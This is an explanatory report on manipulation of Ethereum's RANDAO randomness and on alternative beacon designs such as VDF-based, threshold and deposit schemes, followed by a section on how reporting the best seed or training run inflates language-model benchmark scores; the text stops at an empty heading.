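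In the first pattern, 40% of a skipped block's reward rolls over to the next block, so an attacker who also holds the next slot loses less by skipping. In the second, a run of k consecutive blocks earns k√k times the reward for one block, so four in a row earn as much as eight separate ones. In the third, a run of five or more earns a bonus equal to the reward for ten blocks. The bonus represents the profit from schemes that need several blocks in a row, such as distorting a price feed that other programs rely on.

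Their solver estimates the decision process by random sampling and gives upper and lower bounds on the answer. The table compares their lower bounds with the earlier results. Each figure is the gain over an honest party with the same stake and pattern of rewards.

| Model | 5% of stake | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding, equal rewards (Alpturer and Weinberg) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
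| Withholding and forking, equal rewards (Nagy and colleagues) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Withholding, 40% of reward rolls over (Alpturer and colleagues) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Withholding, bonus for five in a row (Alpturer and colleagues) | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.3% |

The choice of model hardly matters for parties with up to 10% of the stake, because they rarely get five blocks in a row or a chance to fork, however cleverly they use their tails. For a large pool, a bonus for long runs can double the incentive. At 15% of the stake, the gain is 2.7% when all blocks are equal, 3.1% with a bonus for five in a row, and 3.2% with the k√k pattern.

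The evidence that these patterns are realistic is mixed. Rollover exists for the protocol's own rewards, since the block after an empty slot earns about twice the usual amount. Whether MEV rolls over is harder to measure because empty slots are so rare. Alpturer and colleagues describe both patterns for consecutive blocks as illustrations and note that such profits are currently weak on Ethereum. However, a real attacker could fork and respond to the actual fees on offer in a given slot, while their modelled attacker can do neither. No published result yet combines forking with uneven rewards.

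### Longer epochs and fines for skipping

Longer epochs would reduce the gain. Alpturer and colleagues find this for an attacker with 35% of the stake, under every reward pattern they tried. The likely reason is that long tails are no more common in a longer epoch, while a party's share of the blocks varies less from one outcome to another. With 20% of the stake, a party averages 6.4 blocks in a 32-slot epoch, with a standard deviation of 2.3. In a 128-slot epoch, the average is 25.6 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The average quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles, so the same number of choices yields roughly half the relative gain.

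Ethereum could also fine proposers for skipping slots. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine that covers the last eight slots of an epoch. For a single missed slot, the fine is largest for the final slot and falls steadily to one-eighth of that amount for the eighth from the end. It increases when several of these slots are empty, so missing the last two costs about twice as much as missing only the last. If the fine is large enough, an attacker can do hardly any better than an honest validator.

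Any penalty for silence also punishes honest validators who lose their connections. People who run a validator at home miss about 1–2% of their slots by accident. The proposed fine would penalize them fairly lightly. If it applied to every miss in the last eight slots, an isolated accidental miss at a random point in the epoch would cost, on average, about 16% of what it would under a flat fine with the same basic rate.

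The published fines cover attackers with 5% to 10% of the stake, who have little to gain. Deterring larger attackers would take larger fines. Forking makes the fines harder to design, because an abandoned block also leaves an empty slot, and the rule would have to avoid fining the proposer whose block the attacker forked out.

Neither measure removes the choice. *Unpredictable RANDAO*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, would have a committee jointly produce each contribution. An attacker with a tail of k slots could then choose among only k + 1 outcomes instead of 2ᵏ. Nagy and colleagues would prefer to replace RANDAO, for example with a beacon that uses a slow function to delay the result until it is too late to react.

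### Has anyone done it?

Nobody has found convincing evidence of manipulation on the live network. The evidence against large-scale manipulation is quite good, but the evidence against rare, isolated attempts is weak.

The simplest check is whether proposers miss more slots at the end of an epoch. Alpturer and Weinberg plotted the share of empty slots by position over about 125,000 epochs. The average was 0.95%, with no noticeable rise near the end. The first three slots were empty more often, which they attribute to proposers having less time to react to their assignments. An optimal attacker with 20% of the stake would stand out in this plot, because it would leave one slot in 340 empty, or about one every eleven epochs, always at the end of an epoch.

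Nagy and colleagues used public lists of who runs which validators to study individual companies and pools from September 2022 to October 2024. When a party publishes every block in its tail, all its contributions are public, so anyone can calculate what it would have gained by skipping some. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published every block on 4,954 occasions when it would have done better by skipping some. Lido's validators, taken together, did so on 12,883 occasions.

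By contrast, Lido's validators missed at least one tail slot in only 80 epochs, and Coinbase's in 71. Even if every miss was deliberate, both passed up nearly all their opportunities to manipulate RANDAO.

It is harder to tell whether any of those misses were deliberate, because a deliberate skip leaves the same record as a server crash. A proposer that skips a slot doesn't publish its signature, and nobody else can calculate it without the secret key. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the RANDAO value would have been, or whether the proposer benefited from changing it. Forking is easier to examine because the abandoned block was published with its signature, so anyone can compare the two outcomes.

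Withholding therefore has to be detected statistically. If an entity skips slots to improve its assignments, it should receive more slots than expected two epochs after its misses. Nagy and colleagues found no sign of this. After its 80 epochs with misses, Lido received 746 slots, against an expected 752. Coinbase received 222 after its 71, against an expected 228.

If all 71 of Coinbase's misses had been deliberate and had gained one extra slot each, the total would have been five standard deviations above the expected value, so the test would have detected habitual cheating. Five or ten deliberate skips among sixty genuine outages would have gone undetected. The test also depends on the public lists, so it would miss a group of validators whose common owner is unknown.

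For forking, they found only two cases in two years where a Lido validator displaced another proposer's block and Lido ended up with more slots, eight instead of seven each time. Both could easily be accidents, since late blocks are sometimes displaced for ordinary reasons.

We can only guess why large stakers have not taken this money. Wahrstätter estimated that Coinbase could have gained only seven blocks in the first week of July 2023, on top of an expected 3,528, and suggested that this might not be worth the damage to its reputation. His estimate leaves out tails of a single slot, which provide most of the opportunities for a staker of Coinbase's size. Interpolating between Alpturer and Weinberg's results gives nearly 50 blocks, which is still only 1.3% of the expected number. Wahrstätter also expected that the community would notice large-scale manipulation and might agree to confiscate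 the culprit's deposit, which is known as *social slashing*. Nagy and colleagues doubt that a decentralised community could easily agree on such a punishment or enforce it.

Reputation and statistical tests offer less protection against an attack on one valuable slot. In simulations by Tapolcai and colleagues, the 28% pool sacrificed an average of 1.1 of its own slots and displaced 0.5 of other people's. A few empty slots over several epochs look like ordinary network trouble, and the tests need dozens of misses by the same party to detect anything.

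## How can a beacon take the choice away from the last revealer?

A proposer at the end of an Ethereum epoch can manipulate RANDAO because it can compute each possible outcome in a fraction of a second. If that calculation took an hour, the proposer would have to publish or skip its block long before learning which choice was better, so several beacons use a deliberately slow function. Others let the remaining members finish the calculation when someone goes silent, or penalize members who do. The best of these designs stop attackers from changing the result, but many still let them learn it before everyone else.

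### A calculation that nobody can hurry

The usual slow function is repeated squaring. Start with a number x, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and repeat T times. The result is

y = x^(2^T) mod N.

Take N = 77 and x = 2. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The next seven give 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so ten squarings end at 16. Extra computers are little help, because nobody can start the sixth squaring before finishing the fifth.

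Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the ten squarings. The powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, so only the remainder of the exponent after division by 60 matters. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. The shortcut would be almost as easy for a billion squarings.

The factors of N must therefore stay unknown to everyone. Anybody can factor 77, so real systems use numbers with around 600 digits. But a person who makes N by multiplying two primes knows both of them. One solution is a ceremony in which many parties jointly produce N without any of them learning its factors. Another is to replace multiplication modulo N with arithmetic in a class group, which has no secret factors. Choi notes that this avoids the ceremony but makes computation slower.

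The security of repeated squaring depends on Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's 1996 assumption that the fastest way to get y without the factors of N takes T sequential steps. Choi cites a proof that finding a faster way is as hard as factoring N, but it covers only attackers limited to the ordinary operations of arithmetic modulo N.

A *verifiable delay function* (VDF) adds a quick way to check the answer. It consists of three algorithms:

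1. **Setup** takes a security level and a delay T, and produces the public parameters, such as N.
2. **Evaluate** takes an input x and produces the output y and a short proof π. This takes T sequential steps.
3. **Verify** takes x, y and π, and quickly accepts or rejects them.

Each input must have only one output that Verify will accept. Otherwise, whoever runs the slow calculation could choose among several valid outputs and would gain the advantage that the last revealer had.

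### Checking a billion squarings

Without a proof, checking y would require repeating all T squarings. Wesolowski and Pietrzak each found a way to avoid this.

In Wesolowski's proof, the evaluator computes y, and a hash of x and y then selects a prime number ℓ. The evaluator divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, and publishes π = x^q. Because 2^T = qℓ + r, the checker only has to confirm that

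π^ℓ · x^r = y (mod N).

In the example with N = 77, suppose the hash selects ℓ = 3. Dividing 1,024 by 3 gives 341 with remainder r = 1, so the proof is 2^341, which is 46 modulo 77. The checker computes 46³, which is 8 modulo 77, and multiplies by 2¹ to get 16. The checker can find r without doing the long calculation, and the exponents ℓ and r stay small however large T is. A cheat who had settled on a wrong y would need to find an ℓ-th root of an essentially arbitrary number, which is assumed to be infeasible without the factors of N.

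Pietrzak's proof shows that T squarings lead from x to y by repeatedly halving the claim. The evaluator publishes the midpoint μ, reached after T/2 squarings. This leaves two shorter claims, that T/2 squarings lead from x to μ and that another T/2 lead from μ to y. The checker picks a random number r and merges them into a single claim, that T/2 squarings lead from x^r · μ to μ^r · y. If either of the shorter claims was false, the merged one is almost certainly false too. The two sides repeat this until the claim is short enough to check directly. The proof takes about 30 rounds for a billion squarings, and a hash can supply the random numbers so that the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

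Wesolowski's proof is a single number, no matter how long the delay is. Pietrzak's proof is longer and slower to check, but the evaluator can produce it faster.

### Unicorn: publish first, compute later

Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed the Unicorn protocol in 2015, before VDFs existed, using an older slow function. Choi describes an updated version with a VDF:

1. **Collect.** During a fixed window, each participant openly publishes a random number. At the deadline, everyone hashes all the numbers together to get x.
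2. **Evaluate.** Somebody runs the VDF on x and publishes y with its proof. The beacon output is the hash of y.

There are no commitments, so the last participant sees all the other numbers before choosing one. Seeing them doesn't help, because the participant can't find out in time what result any choice would produce. Nobody can spoil the result by going silent either, because there is no reveal step.

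This protection works only if the delay is longer than the collection window. Suppose the window lasts ten minutes and all the honest participants publish in the first few seconds. If the delay is nine minutes, an attacker can pick a number, run the VDF and see the outcome with almost a minute left. An attacker with 1,024 machines can test 1,024 numbers in that time, because separate evaluations can run in parallel. If the delay is eleven minutes, none of those evaluations finishes before the deadline, so the attacker has to choose a number without knowing the outcome.

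Faster hardware shrinks this margin because the protocol fixes the number of squarings, not the time they take. If honest evaluators need eleven minutes and the attacker's chips are twice as fast, the attacker finishes in five and a half and can grind. To be safe against an attacker who is A times faster, the delay on honest hardware must be more than A times the window. A ten-minute window then needs a delay of over 20 minutes if A is 2, and over 100 minutes if A is 10. A wider margin makes everyone wait longer for every result.

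Bonneau points out that a faster attacker who can't finish the computation before the deadline still learns the result early. With a 30-minute delay and chips twice as fast, the attacker knows the result 15 minutes before the public does. A lottery that uses Unicorn should therefore stop selling tickets before the collection window closes.

Unicorn needs only one honest participant. Even if 999 of 1,000 contributions come from a single attacker, the remaining one makes x unpredictable. The participants must agree on exactly which numbers arrived in time, because anyone who could change the list after seeing the result could again influence it. Someone also has to run the slow function every time, but it doesn't matter who, since there is only one valid answer and anyone can check it.

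Publishing every contribution gets expensive when there are many participants. In Cornucopia, which Choi developed with Christ and Bonneau, a coordinator collects the contributions, publishes one short commitment to the whole set, and sends each participant a proof that their contribution is in it. Because one honest contribution is enough, participants who trust their own computers need to check only that their own contribution is included. If a dishonest coordinator leaves people out, they will notice.

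Cleve's limit on coin flips with a dishonest majority does not apply to Unicorn, because the theorem assumes that an attacker can compute every outcome before acting, and Unicorn's slow function prevents that. Bonneau reports a 2025 proof that, under the usual assumption that messages arrive within a known time, any fair protocol that survives a dishonest majority must contain some kind of delay function.

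### Bicorn: a delay only when someone withholds

Unicorn makes everyone wait for a slow function even when nobody cheats. Bicorn, by Choi, Arun, Tyagi and Bonneau, uses commit-reveal and runs the slow function only if someone fails to reveal. It relies on *timed commitments*, which Boneh and Naor introduced in 2000. These are sealed values that anyone can force open by doing T sequential steps of work.

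Before the first run, someone picks a public number g and computes h = g^(2^T) by repeated squaring. This has to be done only once, and later runs can reuse it. Each run then has two or three steps:

1. **Commit.** Each participant i picks a secret αᵢ and publishes cᵢ = g^αᵢ.
2. **Reveal.** Each participant publishes αᵢ, and everyone checks that it matches cᵢ. If all the values are there, the output is the product of all the h^αᵢ, which takes almost no time to compute.
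3. **Recover.** If anyone stays silent, somebody multiplies all the commitments together and squares the product T times.

Recovery gives the same output as a complete reveal, because squaring g^αᵢ T times gives h^αᵢ. With N = 77, g = 2 and ten squarings, h is 16. Suppose Alice picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8, and Bob picks 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 32. If both reveal, the output is 16³ × 16⁵ = 16⁸, which is 4 modulo 77. If Bob disappears, Alice multiplies 8 by 32 to get 256, which is 25 modulo 77. Squaring 25 ten times modulo 77 also gives 4. One recovery is enough even if nobody reveals.

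The delay must again be longer than the commitment window, or an attacker could force open the honest participants' commitments and then choose its own to get a result it prefers.

In Bicorn as described so far, an attacker who commits last can publish a number that cancels everyone else's contributions and leaves a product whose output the attacker has already computed. Choi and his co-authors offer three ways to prevent this. Participants can prove that they know the secret behind their commitment, which an attacker who only computed a cancelling number can't do. They can publish a hash of their commitment in an earlier round, before seeing anyone else's commitment. Or the protocol can raise each commitment to a power that depends on all the others, so that changing one commitment changes every exponent.

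In the version with proofs, every proof must be checked in every run, even when the participant later reveals a matching secret. Otherwise, an attacker can publish a valid commitment with a faulty proof and wait for everyone else to reveal. If the attacker then reveals too, nobody checks the proof and the contribution counts. If the attacker stays silent, the recovery step checks the proof and throws the contribution out. The attacker can therefore choose between two outputs, just as in plain commit-reveal.

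Even a correct version of Bicorn lets a lone withholder learn the result early. If everyone except Bob has revealed, Bob knows all the secrets and can use the fast formula, while the others lack his secret and have to do the T squarings. Bob can't change the output, but he can learn it before anyone else, by the full length of the delay. Choi thinks this is unavoidable in any protocol that is fast when everyone cooperates and slow when someone doesn't, because a group of attackers can always pool their secrets and run the fast version in private. Bets on the output must therefore close before the commitment deadline.

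Bicorn makes sense for small, reliable groups. If each participant responds 99% of the time, everyone responds in 90% of runs with ten participants, but in only 37% with a hundred. With a thousand, somebody is almost always missing, so Bicorn works like Unicorn but is more complicated.

Bicorn isn't especially cheap either; its main advantage is speed. In Choi's tests on Ethereum, its least expensive variant cost each participant about 570,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), against about 110,000 for plain commit-reveal. Unicorn cost about 85,000 per participant, plus 2.3 million per run to check the VDF proof. By these figures, Bicorn costs less in total than Unicorn only with four participants or fewer.

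### RandRunner: a chain with no choices in it

RandRunner, which Schindler and colleagues published in 2021, uses this shortcut. Each member creates their own N and keeps its factors secret. The member can then evaluate their own VDF at once, while everyone else has to evaluate it by repeated squaring.

The members then take turns as leader, in a fixed order or one that depends on the previous output. In each round:

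1. Everyone hashes the previous output to get the input to the leader's VDF.
2. The leader uses the secret factors to compute the answer immediately, and publishes it with a proof.
3. If the leader stays silent, the others compute the same answer the slow way.

Once the members have fixed their parameters and a starting value, every later output is determined. Nobody contributes fresh randomness after that, so nobody can bias the outputs. The beacon also keeps running if the network fails completely, because each member can keep computing the outputs alone. When leaders cooperate, it can publish results much more often than the delay would otherwise allow. However, it needs a known list of members, while anybody can join a round of Unicorn.

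The attacker's remaining advantage is that it can predict outputs. A group that holds several turns in a row can compute all those outputs at once and withhold them, so everyone else has to compute them slowly. Meanwhile, the group can start computing the outputs of the honest leaders' turns that follow by repeated squaring.

How far ahead the attackers get depends on their share of the turns and the speed of their hardware. Suppose ten members take turns in a fixed order, and four are dishonest and always withhold. The public then needs four delays to get through a cycle. The attackers need six, one for each honest leader whose factors they don't know, so the public keeps catching up. With six dishonest members, the public needs six delays and the attackers need four, so the attackers' lead grows with every cycle. Four attackers can also pull ahead if their chips are twice as fast, because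 they can then finish their six delays in the time the public takes for three.

Choi reports that when attackers are a minority and have no speed advantage, they can predict fewer outputs ahead than they have members. Being able to predict a few outputs might not matter for a jury lottery held once a year, but it could matter for a blockchain, where knowing the next few proposers helps an attacker decide whom to knock offline.

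### What became of VDFs

Choi's dissertation (2025) concludes that delay-based beacons "stand above the competition" in scalability, flexibility and robustness, if secure delay functions can be built. It also notes that few systems use them, which Ethereum's experience helps to explain.

The first verifiable delay functions (VDFs) appeared in June 2018. The following April, Protocol Labs' *Collaboration with the Ethereum Foundation on VDFs* (2019) announced a joint project to develop at least one that was secure, efficient and usable. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Khovratovich, 2021) outlined how Ethereum would use a VDF. Validators would supply the random contributions, and an evaluator would run the VDF on the combined value. A proposer with a long run of final slots would still have as many combinations of blocks to publish or skip, but it couldn't tell which was best until those slots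 had passed.

Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, members of the Ethereum Foundation's cryptography team, write in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the team first tried repeated squaring modulo N. That required a ceremony to create N, and the security company ZenGo found an attack on the planned ceremony during an audit. The team then switched to MinRoot, a function they had designed to be simple to build in hardware, which needs no secret factors. *MinRoot* (2022) proposed it as an improvement on the earlier candidates Sloth++ and VeeDo, and offered bounties for research into attacking it.

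MinRoot was meant to be a function that no attacker could compute more than twice as fast as the reference hardware, even with huge numbers of processors. Leading cryptanalysts spent three days on it at a workshop and found a way to split up its main step, which takes a root in a 256-bit number system. The attack uses 2^25 processors (about 34 million) and 2^40 units of memory, and it also works against Sloth++ and VeeDo.

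Nobody is likely to build that machine for the sake of a few extra blocks. The time it would save also depends on how quickly the processors can exchange data. Herold and colleagues say that a larger number system could counter this attack, but they were more worried that the designers hadn't known what to look for. The designers had tested MinRoot against the kinds of attack that break hash functions and encryption, which revealed little about whether a function can be sped up. Cryptographers have decades of experience with hash functions but very little with delay functions. The team did not recommend using VDFs in Ethereum for the time being.

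In August 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin compared the 2023 roadmap with the current draft. VDFs had moved further down the list and protection against quantum computers had moved up, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin's Ethereum Roadmap Prioritizes Quantum Readiness and Privacy*.

The two changes are consistent with each other. A large quantum computer could factor N and find the equivalent shortcut in a class group. Choi's comparison of beacons lists every VDF-based design as unsafe against such machines. The Ethereum Foundation's draft roadmap, *strawmap* (2026), calls for long-term security based on hash functions, which quantum computers threaten much less. Baird (2026), in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, reports that other large blockchains are preparing for the same change.

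Hash functions don't easily yield a VDF. Hashing a value a billion times in a row is slow, but the obvious way to check the result is to repeat the whole computation. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, studied VDFs built only from an idealised hash function. *Impossibility of VDFs in the ROM* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result as showing that no such VDF can exist if its setup is public and its outputs are unique. The result doesn't rule out designs that go beyond the idealised model, such as a long chain of hashes with a general-purpose proof that a computer ran it correctly. Choi also lists proposals based on lattice problems, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers.

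The main example of a VDF in production is in Chia, a blockchain launched in 2021, which uses it to agree on blocks. Bonneau said in his 2025 talk that Chia's VDF uses repeated squaring in a class group, with Wesolowski's proofs. Chia therefore needs no setup ceremony, but it depends on the same quantum-vulnerable mathematics.

### drand: any eleven members can finish the job

Threshold beacons, which need no slow function, split a secret key among their members. A large enough group can use the key together, but no member ever holds all of it.

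Shamir's method hides the key in a curve. If the key is 5 and any two of three members should be able to use it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The members receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key. A curve with more bends requires more members. In practice, each member deals out shares of their own random curve and everyone adds up the shares they receive, so nobody ever knows the total, which is the key.

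The members can sign a message without reconstructing the key. In the BLS signature scheme, which Ethereum's validators also use, the signature is H^5, where H is the message turned into an element of a suitable group. Members 1 and 2 publish H^8 and H^11. Anyone can then compute

(H^8)² ÷ H^11 = H^(16 − 11) = H^5.

If member 1 is offline, members 2 and 3 get the same signature from H^11 and H^14, since (H^11)³ ÷ (H^14)² = H^(33 − 28) = H^5. The signature doesn't depend on who took part, so a member can't influence it by staying silent.

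The beacon drand has worked this way since 2019. In March 2025 it had 20 members, any 11 of whom could sign, and it published 256 random bits every 30 seconds. Each output is the hash of a joint signature on the round number and the previous output.

The arrangement fails if 11 members conspire, because they can combine their shares, recover the key and compute every future output until the key is replaced. Nobody else could tell. They still can't change an output, because each message has only one valid signature. Ten members could also stop the beacon by going silent, since the other ten would be one short of the number needed to sign.

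The key determines every later output, so anyone who could influence its creation could influence the beacon. Bonneau says the setup must also be a fair random draw, and he recommends changing the key from time to time. A quantum computer able to break BLS would have the same effect on drand as a conspiracy of 11.

Some beacons combine the same kind of secret sharing with fresh contributions. In Scrape, which Cascudo and David published in 2017, each participant commits to a random number and gives the others encrypted shares of it. If the participant doesn't reveal the number, a majority can reconstruct it. New randomness enters in every round, so one leaked key doesn't expose all future outputs. However, this design needs much more communication, and a dishonest majority can do more harm. It can open the honest contributions early and then choose its own to match, so it can bias the result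 as well as predict it.

Whether an honest majority is a safe assumption depends on who the members are. Choi cites the 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin network as a case where the assumption failed. A theft of money is visible afterwards, but drand's users would have no way to notice that 11 members had been computing its outputs before their release.

### Paying for silence

A simpler approach is to keep plain commit-reveal and fine participants who withhold their reveals, as the original RANDAO scheme of 2016 did by taking their deposits. Researchers have proposed similar fines for missed slots on Ethereum.

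Suppose withholding forces a new draw that gives the last revealer a 10% chance at a prize of $10,000. The redraw is worth $1,000, so a deposit of $1,001 deters a rational participant who has no other stake in the result. But someone who has also bet $1 million on the outcome elsewhere would still accept losing the deposit. The organisers of a single lottery can estimate the sums at stake, but the operators of a public beacon can't, because they don't know who is using it.

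Deposits can also become very large. Choi reports that the original kind of scheme needs deposits on the order of n² coins for n participants to be fair. *Economically Viable Randomness*, which Yakira and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs only one coin per contribution because it can produce a result when about two-thirds of the participants reveal. To block the result, around a third of them would have to stay silent and lose their coins.

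Two-thirds of the participants could also collude to learn the result early. To deter this, the scheme pays n coins to any colluder who reports the plot, and everyone else loses their deposit. This works in theory because the scheme assumes that nobody can make more than n/3 coins by cheating, which again requires knowing what the beacon's output is worth.

### Shuffling the order

In ordinary commit-reveal, an attacker can become the last revealer simply by waiting. Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, take away that option by having the participants reveal in a random order. Each participant picks a secret and hashes it twice, which produces a seal inside another seal:

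1. **Commit.** Everyone publishes the double hash and leaves a deposit.
2. **First reveal.** Everyone publishes the single hash. Together these values determine the order for the next step.
3. **Second reveal.** The participants publish their secrets in that order. The output is the hash of all the secrets.

Whoever reveals last can still compute the result and refuse to reveal. The shuffle only makes it rarer for an attacker to be in that position. An attacker who runs three out of ten participants will be last in 30% of rounds and will hold the last two places in about 7%. The first reveal also has a last revealer, who can see the coming order and could abandon the round if it looks bad. Only the deposit discourages participants from withholding in either reveal.

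Lee and Gee leave the security proofs and the economic analysis to future work, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown. In their tests, a round with ten participants run entirely on Ethereum used about 2.5 million gas. Moving most of the messages off the blockchain cut this to about 176,000, and a round with three participants cost around $4.46 at late-2024 prices. The cheaper version relies on a leader who gathers the secrets and submits them all at once. The leader seems to become a new last revealer, because they know the output before submitting the secrets.

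### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each VDF's delay is long enough that the attacker's hardware can't compute the output before the reveal deadline. "All but one" means that one honest participant is enough to keep the output fair.

| Design | Dishonest share it tolerates | Delay | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commit-reveal | None | None | Withhold a value and so bias the result |
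| Unicorn with a VDF | All but one | In every round | Learn the result early with faster hardware |
| Bicorn | All but one | Only if someone withholds | Learn the result early by withholding, and make everyone else wait |
| RandRunner | All but one against bias, under half against long-range prediction | Only if the leader withholds | Know some outputs in advance |
| Secret-shared contributions (Scrape) | Under half | None | Nothing as a minority, but bias the result as a majority |
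| Threshold beacon (drand) | Under half | None | Nothing as a minority, but predict or halt the beacon as a majority |
| Deposits (RANDAO, 2016) | All but one, if the deposit exceeds any possible gain | None, unless a round restarts | Pay to withhold |
| Commit-Reveal² | No proven figure | None, unless a round restarts | Pay to withhold when the shuffle puts the attacker last |

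## How much does reporting the best seed or run inflate a benchmark score?

Reporting the best of ten runs adds seven to nine points to a small language model's score on 30-question mathematics tests. Doing so adds at most a point or two when the test has thousands of questions, or when each score already averages dozens of answers to every question. Choosing the best training run can add several points even on a long test. These figures are what someone could gain by choosing, and there is much less evidence about how often anyone does it deliberately.

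### Short mathematics tests

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its work at length before it answers. Developers often compare such models on competition problems, and the most popular problem sets are small. AIME'24, for instance, has 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed alone changes a model's scores. They ran nine open models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, under 20 seeds each. A model's scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24 and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40 questions.

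In one passage they describe the 15 points as a standard deviation, which can't be right if the answers are independent. Scores vary most when a model has an even chance on each of the 30 questions, and even then the standard deviation is only 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Most of the standard deviations they later report on AIME'24 are between 3 and 7 points.

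Those later results cover models that other developers made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Each figure is the average of ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
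| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Someone who ran DeepSeek's original model ten times on AIME'24 and reported the best run could expect a score of 36.1%, according to the best-of-k formula. Only FastCuRL and DeepScaleR have a higher average, and picking the best run requires no training.

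The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. They also write that the gains from recent methods fall entirely within the range of the original model's own runs, so a single run can't show whether those methods work. They do accept DeepScaleR's improvement as real. Its ten-run average on AIME'24 is 8.3 points above the original model's, a difference of more than three standard errors.

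*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores from 64 runs of the same DeepSeek model on AIME'24. They ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with an average of 31.2% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The best of ten scores drawn at random from this list averages 40%, as the best-of-k formula predicts.

Larger models varied about as much. The 7-billion-parameter version scored between 36.7% and 70.0%, so its best run beat the 69.2% average of a version twice its size. A longer test narrowed the range somewhat. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the smallest model scored between 34.3% and 48.0%.

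### Averages that contain only one or two draws

The usual remedy is to average many runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for tests this small, and DeepSeek averages 64 runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, an average of 64 has a standard error of 0.7, but only if the runs are independent.

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when repeated runs are not independent. They picked 16 seeds at random, ran each test 16 times with each seed, and averaged the results for each seed. With the smallest model, the average stopped changing after one or two repeats, so it contained only one or two real draws. Its value on AIME'24 ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%, depending on the seed. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers varied between repeats, but its averages still ranged from 58.1% to 76.2%. If the runs had been independent, the 16 averages would normally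 have spread over about five points. A developer could therefore search for a lucky seed, run the test 16 times with it, and report what looks like a careful average.

To measure ordinary noise, they ran the whole 64-run evaluation twice with identical settings and used the difference as a baseline for judging other effects. On AIME'24, the difference was 0.0 for 18 of the 20 models. Independent averages would usually differ by more, about 0.8 points for the smallest DeepSeek model, so the two trials probably reused most of the same random numbers. If so, the baseline is too low, and some of the one- or two-point effects they attribute to other settings could be noise. The wide spread among the 64 individual runs doesn't depend on the baseline.

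Running the same model on a different computer can also change its score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that average scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each average covered ten runs, as most of theirs on this test did, chance alone would produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest cluster. The hardware may well have had an effect, but probably one smaller than the raw gaps.

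### Choosing among training runs

In all the runs so far, finished models answered the same questions again. A developer can also repeat the training, and in that case a longer test offers much less protection against an inflated score.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning models (training existing models further) to reason in Greek. Its retraining experiment, mentioned earlier for its wide spread, gave scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% from three seeds. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the differences. The run that scored 68.7% left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This omission spoiled hundreds of answers, and the run's score on logic questions was about 20 points lower.

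Before this experiment, the researchers had spent several weeks building new training datasets to fix what looked like small losses of accuracy. Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds. They calculated that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per version, and a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

How much picking the best seed can inflate a score depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and 18.2 points on one version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. (They call these figures variances,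 but their formula gives standard deviations.) They also checked a popular belief among programmers that 42 is a lucky seed, and found no seed that was consistently best.

A spread of 18 points suggests that some runs learnt almost nothing. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) found this in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, when they trained RoBERTa-large 59 times to spot false answers to questions. (Jaewon Choi is not the Choi who wrote about beacons.) The average score was 88%, but almost no run scored that. Most scored about 97%, and twelve scored below 70%, several of them close to the 50% expected from guessing.

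The best-of-k formula assumes a bell curve, so it does not apply here. A developer who trains this model three times and releases the best version has a less than 1% chance that all three fail. The released model will be as good as its score suggests, but picking the best run exaggerates the reliability of the training method. Someone who follows the same instructions once on the same data has a one-in-five chance of getting a bad model.

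### Simpler models on 2,047 datasets

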